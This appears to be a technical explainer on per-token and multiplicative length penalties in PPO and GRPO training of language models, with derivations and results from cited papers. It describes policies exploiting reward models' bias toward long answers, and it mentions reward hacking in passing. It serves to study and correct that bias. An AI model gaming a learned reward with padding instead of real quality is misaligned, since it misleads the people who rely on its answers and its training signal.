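# Per-token length penalties and their coefficients in PPO-based RLHF

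## Why PPO on a learned reward makes answers longer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect judgements on pairs of answers, fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgements so it can score new answers, and then adjust the language model to raise its scores, with proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the standard algorithm. Language models trained this way tend to write longer answers, and the extra length does not always add anything. The most direct remedy is a length penalty, in which the developer subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the answer. How large that amount should be depends on why answers get longer.

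### From preference pairs to a score

RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. For each prompt x, developers collect two answers and a label indicating which is better. The label may come from a paid annotator, website votes or another AI model.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number R(x, y) for a prompt x and a whole answer y. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual recipe for fitting it, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

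P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 between two scores means even odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

averaged over all pairs, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Only the gap matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The loss also contains no reason for any label. If chosen answers are longer more often than not, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring long answers higher, whether or not the annotators cared about length.

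### From one score to a signal for every token

During reinforcement learning the language model goes by the name of policy. PPO adjusts it to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The KL coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the KL term keeps the policy close to the training distribution. The reward model's scores are less trustworthy for answers far from those it was trained on.

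The ideal policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, restate:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

As an invented example, suppose the learned reward rises by 0.001 per extra token, all else equal, and β is 0.04. An answer 100 tokens longer then gains 0.1 in reward. This raises the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the longer answer only from 50% to 52.5%. In the ideal policy, though, it multiplies the longer answer's odds against the shorter one by exp(0.1 / 0.04), or about 12. Real PPO runs may not reach this optimum, but the reward still pushes them toward longer answers.

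PPO works token by token, while the reward model scores only the finished answer. In the scheme that *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, sets out, the KL charge falls on each token and the score arrives at the end. Token t therefore earns

r_t = −β · log(π(y_t) / π₀(y_t)), plus R(x, y) if t is the last token

To work out which tokens deserve credit for the final score, PPO trains a value network V, which predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. The framework starts this network from the reward model's weights. Each token then has an error term,

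δ_t = r_t + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

where V counts as zero once the answer is over. Generalized advantage estimation, the averaging method that PPO uses, adds up these terms from token t onward with fading weights:

A_t = δ_t + c·δ_(t+1) + c²·δ_(t+2) + …, with c between 0 and 1

PPO makes a token more likely in its context when the advantage A_t is positive and less likely when A_t is negative. It also clips each update to keep any single batch of answers from moving the policy far.

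PPO changes the length of answers by changing the probability of the token that ends them. Suppose that at some point in an answer, the policy has a one in five chance of stopping. The reward model would give 0.1 if it stopped and 0.35 on average if it continued. An accurate value network predicts the weighted mean of the two, 0.3. Ignoring the KL penalty, the temporal-difference error is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for stopping and 0.35 − 0.3 = +0.05 for continuing. PPO therefore makes stopping less likely at this point, and does the same at every other point where a longer answer to the same prompt would score slightly better.

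Many recent tests of length penalties use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as removing PPO's value network and estimating advantages from a group of answers. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and, in the usual version, computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that same advantage. GRPO still favors length when the longer answers in a group score higher, because it reinforces all of their tokens.

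### How much answers grow

The most detailed measurements come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, on three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of StackExchange, with upvotes as the label.
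- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in multi-turn conversations. A language model wrote both replies, and the labels come from the instructions it had, such as a request for unhelpful output.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each dataset and ran PPO separately on each for 150 to 200 steps, with β = 0.04 and a batch size of 64. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the main weights unchanged. They compared models on 500 held-out prompts per dataset using AlpacaFarm's 12 simulated annotators, which run on OpenAI models. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which these annotators pick its answer over another model's.

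| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward and length within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate of the PPO model over its starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |

Answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT and grew by about 60% on RLCD. They grew by about a quarter on Stack, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens and the PPO model was hitting the cap. They report that the Stack model tended to write without bound after PPO. The WebGPT average is also not far below the cap, so the Stack and WebGPT figures probably understate the growth.

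The correlations, computed within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, are much stronger than the length bias in the labels. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would match the label in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking the score gap on each training pair over several epochs. The gap stayed near zero on most pairs, meaning that the reward model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, even on pairs where the shorter one was labeled better. Reward models seem to rely on length when they can learn little else.

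Rebalancing the data does not reliably help. The researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it vanished, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues found something similar with newer data, in which the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, prompts included). A standard reward model trained on these pairs still gave scores that correlated with length at 0.53 on a separate benchmark.

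Two results point to the preferences and the reward learned from them, rather than PPO, as the cause of longer answers. Earlier work had tended to dismiss the growth as an artefact of PPO. In a small experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO on that reward did not lengthen answers. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no PPO, did lengthen them, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. A later section covers how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length alone.

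However, a reward that favours length does not always make answers longer. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) ran PPO with a reward model whose scores rose strongly with length, but average length barely changed (2,061 before, 2,048 after). Their starting model already wrote long answers, so there may have been little to gain from making them longer.

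### Newer reward models

Llama-7B and its reward models are old, and developers have since tried to train out length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and one older one. Across all answers in a standard benchmark, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the older model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the recent ones. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The longest candidate ranked first on 30.8% of those prompts, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

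These figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers. PPO can change the answers but not the prompts, so the correlation within a prompt is the better guide. Fein and colleagues also measured this correlation, using 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. It was slightly positive for three of the four recent models (0.07, 0.09 and 0.13) and slightly negative for the fourth (−0.06). The test answers differ from those of Singhal and colleagues, so the comparison is rough, but the drop from values of 0.55 and above is large.

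On mathematics, the bias toward longer answers can reverse. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school math problems from about 170 words to about 480. One recent reward model ranked the concise correct solution above an incorrect one 81% of the time, but ranked the padded version above it only 56% of the time.

The remaining bias may not lengthen answers much. Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO without a length penalty on the reward model with the 0.13 correlation, and mean length rose from 192 tokens to 204, under a cap of 256. This result covers one policy model and one algorithm, and the cap may have limited the length of some answers. Still, anyone adding a length penalty should first check how steeply their reward model's scores rise with length among answers to the same prompt, since a penalty sized for the reward models of 2023 could be far too strong for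 a recent one.

### Reading win rates beside lengths

The judge that compares two finished models can share the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both people and language models often preferred the longer of two answers with the same content, and Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated annotators may do the same. The win rates of 58% and 63% in the table above therefore reflect both answer quality and length, and they mean little without the answer lengths.

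A length-controlled win rate tries to separate the two. The best-known version is used by AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for instruction-following. It fits a statistical model of the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and predicts the win rate if that difference were zero. The correction can be large. Kim and colleagues compared a PPO model trained on an ordinary reward model with one trained on a reward model they had corrected for length bias. Against the same opponent, the raw win rates were 28.5% and 32.6%, respectively. With length controlled, they were 19.0% and 37.2%. The second model's answers were little more than half as long as the first's.

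Fein and colleagues point out that the method learns a single adjustment for all prompts, although the effect of length varies from prompt to prompt. The method also doesn't separate padding from substance, so when a longer answer wins because it contains more information, the adjustment can remove some of the credit it earned.

Separating the effect of padding from that of substance requires changing an answer's length while keeping its content. Kim and colleagues did this with about 50,000 preference pairs, using GPT-4o-mini to write longer and shorter versions with the same meaning. In 47% of the pairs, the reward model reversed its ranking in more than half of the comparisons with these versions. That rate does not apply to preference data in general, because the preferred answer was originally the longer one in every pair, and the automatic rewrites may have lost some content. In the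 remaining pairs, the ranking held in at least half of the comparisons, which suggests that content accounted for much of the reward model's preference.

Longer outputs usually contain both useful additions and unnecessary text. Singhal and colleagues give an example in which their WebGPT model answers a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails and explained that a magnet can sort metal objects, then discussed why a magnet would not help with the glass, the cups or the sand and salt. A fixed per-token penalty reduces the reward by the same amount for each token of the correct choice as for each token of the remarks about cups.

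## How a fixed cost per token changes the reward

The additive penalty takes a fixed price for every token off the learned reward:

R′ = R − αL

The penalised reward is R′ = R − αL, where R is the reward model's score, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and α, the length coefficient, is the reward lost per token. With α = 0.001, a 200-token answer loses 0.2. PPO maximises R′ instead of R, and the KL penalty is unchanged. Choosing α is difficult because the penalty has to counteract any extra reward the reward model already gives longer answers.

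### Two published versions

Singhal and colleagues wrote the penalty as

R′ = R + (1 − L/N)·σ

Here σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in each batch, and N is a length that the researchers set in advance. The reward expands to R + σ − (σ/N)·L, so each token lowers it by σ/N. Every answer in the batch gets the same extra σ, so it doesn't affect which answers PPO favours.

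The paper's main text calls N a maximum length that PPO should not exceed, while the appendix sets it to the starting model's mean length (50 tokens on RLCD, 100 on WebGPT and 200 on Stack) and mentions similar patterns with other settings. The appendix's description fits the formula better, because each additional token lowers the reward by σ/N whether the answer is shorter or longer than N. Answers shorter than N get a bonus and longer ones get a penalty. On WebGPT, the length term lowers the reward of a 200-token answer by one standard deviation relative to a 100-token answer.

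In *ODIN*, a paper on reward models that separate length from quality, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replaced σ/N with a constant α. They argue that cancelling the link between reward and length requires the covariance of the two, which σ leaves out and which can keep changing during training. The objection is sound, because the formula with σ gives the same penalty to two reward models with the same σ, even if one's scores are unrelated to length and the other's follow it closely. A constant does not track the covariance either, and the developer has to search for a good value. Chen and colleagues tried 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 in PPO runs on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens before training.

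### Charging each token or the whole answer

For a response of L tokens, a developer can apply a length penalty of −α at each token, as with the KL penalty, or a single penalty of −αL at the last token, where the learned reward is added.

If the value network is exact and there is no discounting (later rewards count as much as earlier ones), per-token and end-of-answer penalties give every token the same advantage. With a per-token penalty, a token in the middle of an answer immediately receives −α. With an end-of-answer penalty, it receives nothing immediately but makes the final penalty α larger, so the value network's prediction drops by an extra α. The error term δ_t therefore contains the same −α in both cases. At the last token, the end-of-answer method applies the whole penalty of αL, but the value network's prediction already includes α(L − 1) for the earlier tokens, so −α again remains.

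With full returns (c = 1 in generalized advantage estimation), the methods give the same result on average, even if the value network is poor. The advantage is the actual sum of later rewards minus the network's prediction. Applying the whole penalty at the end, rather than at each token, lowers that sum by an extra α for every token already written. The policy can no longer change those tokens, so this difference does not favour one next token over another.

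PPO runs for RLHF typically use no discounting but set c to 0.95. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) show that a reward on the last token is multiplied by c for each token it passes back through. A token 100 places from the end directly receives 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of a penalty applied at the end of the answer. The rest can reach it only through the value network, so the quality of that network matters.

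An extreme case, as illustrative arithmetic, is a network that predicts zero everywhere. Suppose α = 0.001 and the answer has 200 tokens:

| | Charge on token 1 | Charge on token 101 | Charge on token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token pays | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| The answer pays at the end | 0.000007 | 0.001 | 0.200 |

Applying the whole length penalty at the end of an answer attributes most of it to the last few dozen tokens. The token that ends the answer receives the largest share, even though the penalty should encourage stopping. Applying the penalty at each token spreads it more evenly.

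Real value networks do better than this, but they have errors of their own. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language model agents, proves that the bias in the advantages is at most a multiple of the network's largest error, and this multiple approaches two as discounting disappears. Value networks are commonly initialized from the reward model's weights. Yuan and colleagues found that such a network scores unfinished answers too low, which inflates the advantages of early tokens and makes the policy write less. Their PPO runs on competition mathematics shortened answers sharply, although the reward was an automatic correctness check with no evident dependence on length.

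They fixed this by first training the value network on answers from a fixed policy, then using c = 1 for the value network and 0.95 for the policy. The score on a mathematics exam rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), a later training method, kept both changes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that using c = 1 for the policy as well can push answers to be shorter whether or not they are correct, and that it adds noise in proportion to length.

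When length is penalised, it is better to train the value network on R′ before the policy starts to change than to copy it from the reward model, which does not account for the length penalty. Yuan and colleagues did not penalise length, so their results do not show how much this choice matters when length is penalised. Standard GRPO has no value network to initialise and scores the whole answer as R − αL.

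### What the charge does to the ideal policy

The ideal policy under a KL penalty keeps its simple form when the reward includes a length charge. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it as

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − αL) / β)

They go on to use it for direct preference optimization, but they derive it from the same objective that PPO maximises. If two answers have the same learned reward and differ in length by ΔL tokens, the penalty alone multiplies the odds of the longer one by

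exp(−α·ΔL / β)

The numbers in the rest of this derivation are invented. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.001, ten extra tokens multiply the odds by exp(−1), or about 0.37, and fifty multiply them by about 0.007. Doubling both coefficients would leave these factors unchanged, so α is of little use for judging a penalty's strength unless β is also known.

The ratio β/α is the number of extra tokens that cuts the odds to 37% of what they would otherwise be. The table lists this ratio for the values of α and β from Chen and colleagues' PPO searches, though they did not necessarily run every combination.

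| | β = 0.0025 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.00005 | 50 tokens | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| α = 0.0001 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| α = 0.0005 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| α = 0.001 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The penalty hardly affects answers of ordinary length at one corner of the table, while at the opposite corner it makes an answer with even one extra sentence very unlikely. In the formula, the penalty cancels between two answers of equal length, so their relative odds still depend only on the starting model and the learned reward. In the ideal policy, a length penalty therefore moves probability from long answers to short ones without correcting any other fault in the reward model.

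### The break-even coefficient

Whether answers grow or shrink depends on how the charge compares with what the learned reward pays for length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general result that gives the comparison. For any measurable feature of an answer, the ideal policy's mean differs from the starting model's by the covariance between the feature and exp(reward/β), divided by the mean of exp(reward/β). Both are taken over the starting model's answers to one prompt. With length as the feature and R′ as the reward,

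change in mean length = Cov(L, exp(R′/β)) / E[exp(R′/β)]

When differences in R′ are small compared with β, exp(R′/β) is close to a constant times 1 + R′/β, up to a shift that does not matter. The change is then approximately

Cov(L, R − αL) / β = (Cov(R, L) − α·Var(L)) / β

This is zero when

α = b = Cov(R, L) / Var(L)

The length slope b is the slope of the ordinary least-squares line through a plot of reward against length. It measures how much the learned reward rises, on average, per extra token. Substituting it back gives

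change in mean length ≈ Var(L) · (b − α) / β

Longer answers still have an advantage if the per-token penalty is below b, and shorter answers have one if it is above b. The last formula is exact if reward and length are jointly normal. Lamparth and colleagues derive the equivalent result for any set of normally distributed features.

Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, β is 0.01 and b is 0.0012. The third column gives the factor by which reward and penalty together change the odds of an answer 100 tokens longer, if its reward lies on the fitted line.

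| α | Net reward per extra token | Change in odds for 100 extra tokens | Mean length in the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0012 | × 160,000 | 500 |
| 0.0008 | +0.0004 | × 55 | 300 |
| 0.0012 | 0 | × 1 | 200 |
| 0.0016 | −0.0004 | × 0.02 | 100 |

At α = 0.0008, two thirds of break-even, training still pushes the policy toward longer answers. At 0.0016 it pushes just as strongly toward shorter ones. Each increase of 0.0001 in α shortens the ideal policy's mean answer by 25 tokens. A real run stops well short of the ideal policy, so its length changes less, but the direction reverses at the same α. This makes α hard to tune, particularly with a coarse search. If b were 0.0003, the grid of Chen and colleagues would jump from 0.0001, a third of break-even, to 0.0005, well past it.

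The version with σ is strong enough when its cost per token, σ/N, exceeds the slope b. Let ρ be the correlation between reward and length, and let s_R and s_L be their standard deviations. Then b = ρ·s_R/s_L. If σ equals s_R, the cost exceeds b only when s_L/N is larger than ρ. In the example above, b = 0.0012 could come from ρ = 0.6, s_R = 0.1 and s_L = 50. Setting N to the mean length of 200 gives a cost of 0.0005 per token, less than half of break-even. If ρ were zero, the break-even cost would be zero, but the formula would still subtract 0.0005 per token.

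For Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model, with a correlation of 0.72 and N = 100, the penalty would exceed the break-even level only if the lengths of answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation above 72 tokens. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, because σ also includes differences in reward between prompts.

### Measuring the slope

Like the correlation between reward and length, b is a useful guide only when it is estimated by comparing answers to the same prompt. A developer can sample several answers to each prompt, subtract that prompt's mean reward and mean length from each answer's reward and length, and fit one line through all the differences.

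Lamparth and colleagues show that a correlation pooled across prompts can be misleading. They tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within prompts, however, the four recent models all ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. Training a policy on those scores would create a new incentive for short answers, even though the pooled correlation was close to zero.

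Even a well-measured b is an average over prompts, and a fixed α cannot suit prompts with very different values of b. Suppose b is 0.0020 on half the prompts and 0.0004 on the other half. With α = 0.0012 and the other numbers from the table, the ideal mean length would rise by 200 tokens on the first half and fall as far as it could on the second. The overall average might change little even though the length had shifted on both halves.

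Break-even is also not necessarily the best setting. The slope includes reward for useful content that takes words to express, so setting α = b removes the average reward for that content along with the reward for padding. Lamparth and colleagues suggest running the correction at several fractions of its full strength and measuring true quality each time, a test that applies here too. If some fraction improves quality, the full penalty was too large. If none does, the penalty is removing something that a smaller coefficient cannot restore.

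### Why α needs the reward's scale

Reward models have no common unit. Multiplying every score by ten leaves all rankings the same but also multiplies b by ten, so a charge that used to reverse the preference for length might now offset only a fraction of it. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by k at a fixed β gives the same ideal policy as dividing β by k. With a length charge, the algebra is

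(kR − αL) / β = (R − (α/k)·L) / (β/k)

The larger scale therefore weakens both penalties at once, and keeping the old policy requires multiplying α and β by k.

In Singhal and colleagues' runs with no length penalty, mean reward on WebGPT rose from −0.45 to 0.25 while mean length rose by 130 tokens, or about 0.005 per token. On RLCD, it rose from 4.4 to 5.5 over 35 tokens, or about 0.03 per token. These ratios are not estimates of b, because the content changed along with the length. A penalty of α = 0.001 would have offset nearly a fifth of the rise on WebGPT but only about 3% on RLCD. Park and colleagues also needed different coefficients for different data in their direct preference optimization runs. They used 0.01 on dialogue and 0.05 on summaries in one comparison, and up to 0.5 on summaries in another.

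In the version with σ, the per-token penalty scales with the reward model's scores. If the scores grow tenfold, σ and the penalty do too. A developer who uses a constant α has to tune it again after changing the reward model.

When training normalises rewards, the effect of the length penalty depends on whether the code subtracts it before or after normalising. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation s. If the code subtracts αL first, dividing by s scales the reward and the penalty together, which leaves break-even at b and changes only the effective KL coefficient, to β·s. If the code subtracts αL after normalising, the penalty per token is α·s in the original reward units, so the same α penalises length more or less heavily as s changes.

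GRPO's usual normalisation can go further and cancel α altogether. If all the answers in a group have the same learned reward, their scores differ only by the charge, and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives

A_i = (mean length − L_i) / s_L

When the learned rewards in a group are equal, GRPO's normalization cancels the coefficient, so a penalty of 0.0001 per token pushes toward short answers as hard as 0.1 does. When the learned rewards differ widely, the penalty has less effect. Coefficients from GRPO papers are therefore a poor guide for PPO. With GRPO, Lamparth and colleagues used penalties of 0.04 and 0.08 per token at β = 0.02, which are 40 and 80 times the largest value that Chen and colleagues tried with PPO. In the ideal policy, even the smaller penalty would multiply the odds of ten extra tokens by exp(−20). In practice, the larger one cut mean length only from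 204 to 170 tokens.

### Why the slope drifts during training

A value of b measured on the starting model can be wrong a few hundred steps later, because the slope depends on both the reward model and the answers being scored, and training changes the answers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that reward rises with length L with diminishing returns, as R = 0.24·ln(L). The slope is 0.24/L, which is 0.0016 at 150 tokens, 0.0012 at 200 and 0.0008 at 300. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that starts at 200 tokens with a per-token penalty of α = 0.0008 lengthens its answers to about 300 tokens, where the slope equals α. With α = 0.0016, it shortens them to about 150. The drift in length is helpful in this case because it stops at a stable length, so α can be used to choose a target length.

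If the slope of the learned reward instead falls as answers get shorter, a per-token penalty slightly above that slope shortens answers, which lowers the slope and leads to further shortening. Clipping the reward can also flatten the slope. Chen and colleagues tried runs that capped the learned reward at 2 or 4. An answer already at the cap gains no learned reward from more words, so nothing would offset a length penalty added to the capped reward.

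The sign of the slope can also depend on the training prompts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports runs that used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, to train a model that answers questions about images, with a correctness check as the reward. Answers grew longer when training used two datasets together and shrank sharply when it used only one of them. The paper attributes such differences partly to whether longer or shorter answers are more often correct in the data, though the algorithm's loss can also favour one length. Where the slope is negative, any positive α adds to an existing push toward short answers.

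Neither published version of the penalty adjusts to these changes. A constant α stays at the value the developer set, and σ measures the spread of the rewards but not their covariance with length. Singhal and colleagues found that σ stayed fairly constant throughout training, so their penalty per token was close to fixed as well. Re-estimating b would take little extra compute when a run already samples several answers per prompt, as GRPO does. Standard PPO may sample only one, so it would occasionally need extra answers on a small set of prompts.

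## Multiplying the reward by a length factor

A fixed cost per token charges an excellent answer and a useless one at the same rate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that this gives the policy a shortcut, because it can raise its total reward by writing less without writing any better. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

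R′ = R · 1 / (1 + α·L / L̄)

L̄ is the mean length of the answers that GRPO samples for the same prompt. The coefficient α is a pure number here, not an amount of reward per token. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer half that length keeps 86%, and an answer twice that length keeps 60%.

Dividing by the group's mean length makes the penalty relative to each prompt's typical answer length. An extra 300 tokens reduce the reward a little where answers average 3,000 tokens and a lot where they average 300. Some earlier penalties divided by the standard deviation of the lengths instead. On easy prompts, a confident policy writes answers of nearly equal length, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens make an answer an extreme outlier. Li, Lou and colleagues show that this can cause errors on easy problems. When asked to rotate 7 + 2i by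 90 degrees, a model trained with such a penalty wrote one garbled line of arithmetic and got the answer wrong.

### How the factor weakens the length signal

The argument for multiplying depends on what remains of the length term after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Let S be any length term that is higher for shorter answers, and let μ_R and μ_S be the group means of the reward R and of S.

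With an additive penalty, R′ = R + λS, where λ sets the strength. The group mean is μ_R + λμ_S, and subtracting it leaves

R′ − mean = (R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

The length term, λ(S − μ_S), does not contain R, so a short nonsensical answer gets the same bonus as an equally short excellent one.

With a factor, R′ = R·S. The mean of a product is μ_R·μ_S + Cov(R, S), and subtracting it leaves, after regrouping,

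R′ − mean = μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − Cov(R, S)

The covariance is the same for every answer in the group. The length term is now R(S − μ_S), where R is the reward, S is the length factor, and μ_S is the group mean of S. Being shorter therefore adds a tenth as much at R = 0.1 as at R = 1, and nothing at R = 0.

If the reward is a correctness check that returns 0 or 1, multiplying it by the length factor S is equivalent to applying an additive length penalty only to correct answers. Wrong answers score 0 whatever their length, and correct ones score S. Developers of reasoning models already used penalties of this kind. The factor extends the idea to graded rewards, which don't divide answers into right and wrong.

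*SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models with GRPO, also multiplies its reward terms, arguing that length can cancel quality when the terms are added. It warns that a single factor of zero makes the whole reward zero, so its factors for undesirable steps stay above zero, as the GR³ factor does.

Multiplying still lets the policy trade quality for brevity, but the trade-off is a percentage of the reward. With α = 0.33, halving the length of an average answer offsets a 12% fall in its reward, whether from 0.80 to 0.70 or from 0.20 to 0.175.

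The difference from an additive penalty also fades when most answers score well. Near the mean length, each extra token costs about

R·α / (L̄·(1 + α)²)

With α = 0.33 and a mean of 1,000 tokens, the penalty per token is 0.00019 at R = 1 and 0.00017 at R = 0.9. If every answer in a group has a reward between 0.9 and 1, GR³ is practically an additive penalty with a coefficient of 0.00018. The length factor protects quality most when a group contains both good and bad answers.

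### Why the reward must not be negative

Multiplying by a factor below 1 lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. Suppose two answers both score −2, and the factor is 0.75 for the shorter answer and 0.5 for the longer. Their rewards become −1.5 and −1, so the longer answer gets the higher reward. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) state that rewards must be non-negative for the factor to change them in the intended direction, in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, a test of GR³ against a rival method.

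Reward models do not meet this condition by default, because the zero point on their scale is arbitrary. In the WebGPT runs of Singhal and colleagues, mean reward started below zero and ended above it. Multiplying those raw scores by a length factor would have favoured length for typical answers at the start of training and penalised it by the end. Adding a large constant would make every score positive, but the factor would shrink the constant too, so the length penalty would grow with the constant. Many PPO implementations subtract a batch mean, which makes about half the scores negative, so they have to apply the factor first.

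Li, Lou and colleagues avoid the problem by passing the score through a sigmoid:

R = σ(score of the answer − score of a reference answer)

This form of R comes from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Under the Bradley-Terry model, R is the probability that an annotator would prefer the answer to the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. An answer as good as the reference gets 0.5. R rises fastest at that point and more slowly as the answer's score increases further, which limits how much the policy can gain by raising an already high score.

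In some runs, the sigmoid limits length without a separate penalty. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO and no length penalty. With raw scores, answers grew to 2.2 times their starting length on AlpacaEval, and the length-controlled win rate against the starting model fell to 0.1%. With the sigmoid, answers grew to 1.3 times their starting length and the win rate was 70.8%. Rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum, which also keeps them between 0 and 1, gave the second-highest win rate, 67.0%. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no value network that extreme rewards could destabilise.

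### Results on chat

Li, Lou and colleagues tested GR³ on Alibaba's open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using the versions without a separate reasoning phase. They took prompts from a public human preference dataset and used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward model. They ran GRPO for 400 steps with eight answers per prompt, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a cap of 4,096 tokens.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | Mean tokens |
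|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests. With the length factor, answer length barely changed and the score was slightly higher. These scores aren't corrected for length, so any bias toward long answers in the judge would have helped plain GRPO. On AlpacaEval, which does correct for length, the 4B model scored lower after plain GRPO than before training.

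These results are good evidence that the factor works on chat, but they do not show that multiplying is better than subtracting, because the benchmark comparison does not include an additive penalty tuned to give answers of the same length.

### A coefficient of 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat

Developers still have to tune α when they use the factor. Li, Lou and colleagues used 0.33 for mathematics and code but list 0.00133 for chat, about 250 times smaller. At that value, doubling an average answer's length lowers its reward by only 0.13%, which seems far too little to halve the length of a model's answers.

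The flat top of the sigmoid offers a likely explanation. Suppose the raw score rises by b per extra token. The sigmoid's slope is R(1 − R), so an extra token raises R by a fraction b(1 − R). At the mean length, it also lowers the factor by a fraction α/((1 + α)·L̄). Longer answers therefore pay only while

b·(1 − R) > α / ((1 + α)·L̄)

As R approaches 1, the left side shrinks toward zero, so with any positive α, extra length eventually lowers the multiplied reward. With invented values of b = 0.001, a mean length of 1,000 tokens and α = 0.33, extra length stops raising the multiplied reward once answers beat the reference by about 1.1 points of raw score. With α = 0.00133, this happens at about 6.6 points. The differences in R between answers are tiny by then, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which scales them back up to full-sized advantages.

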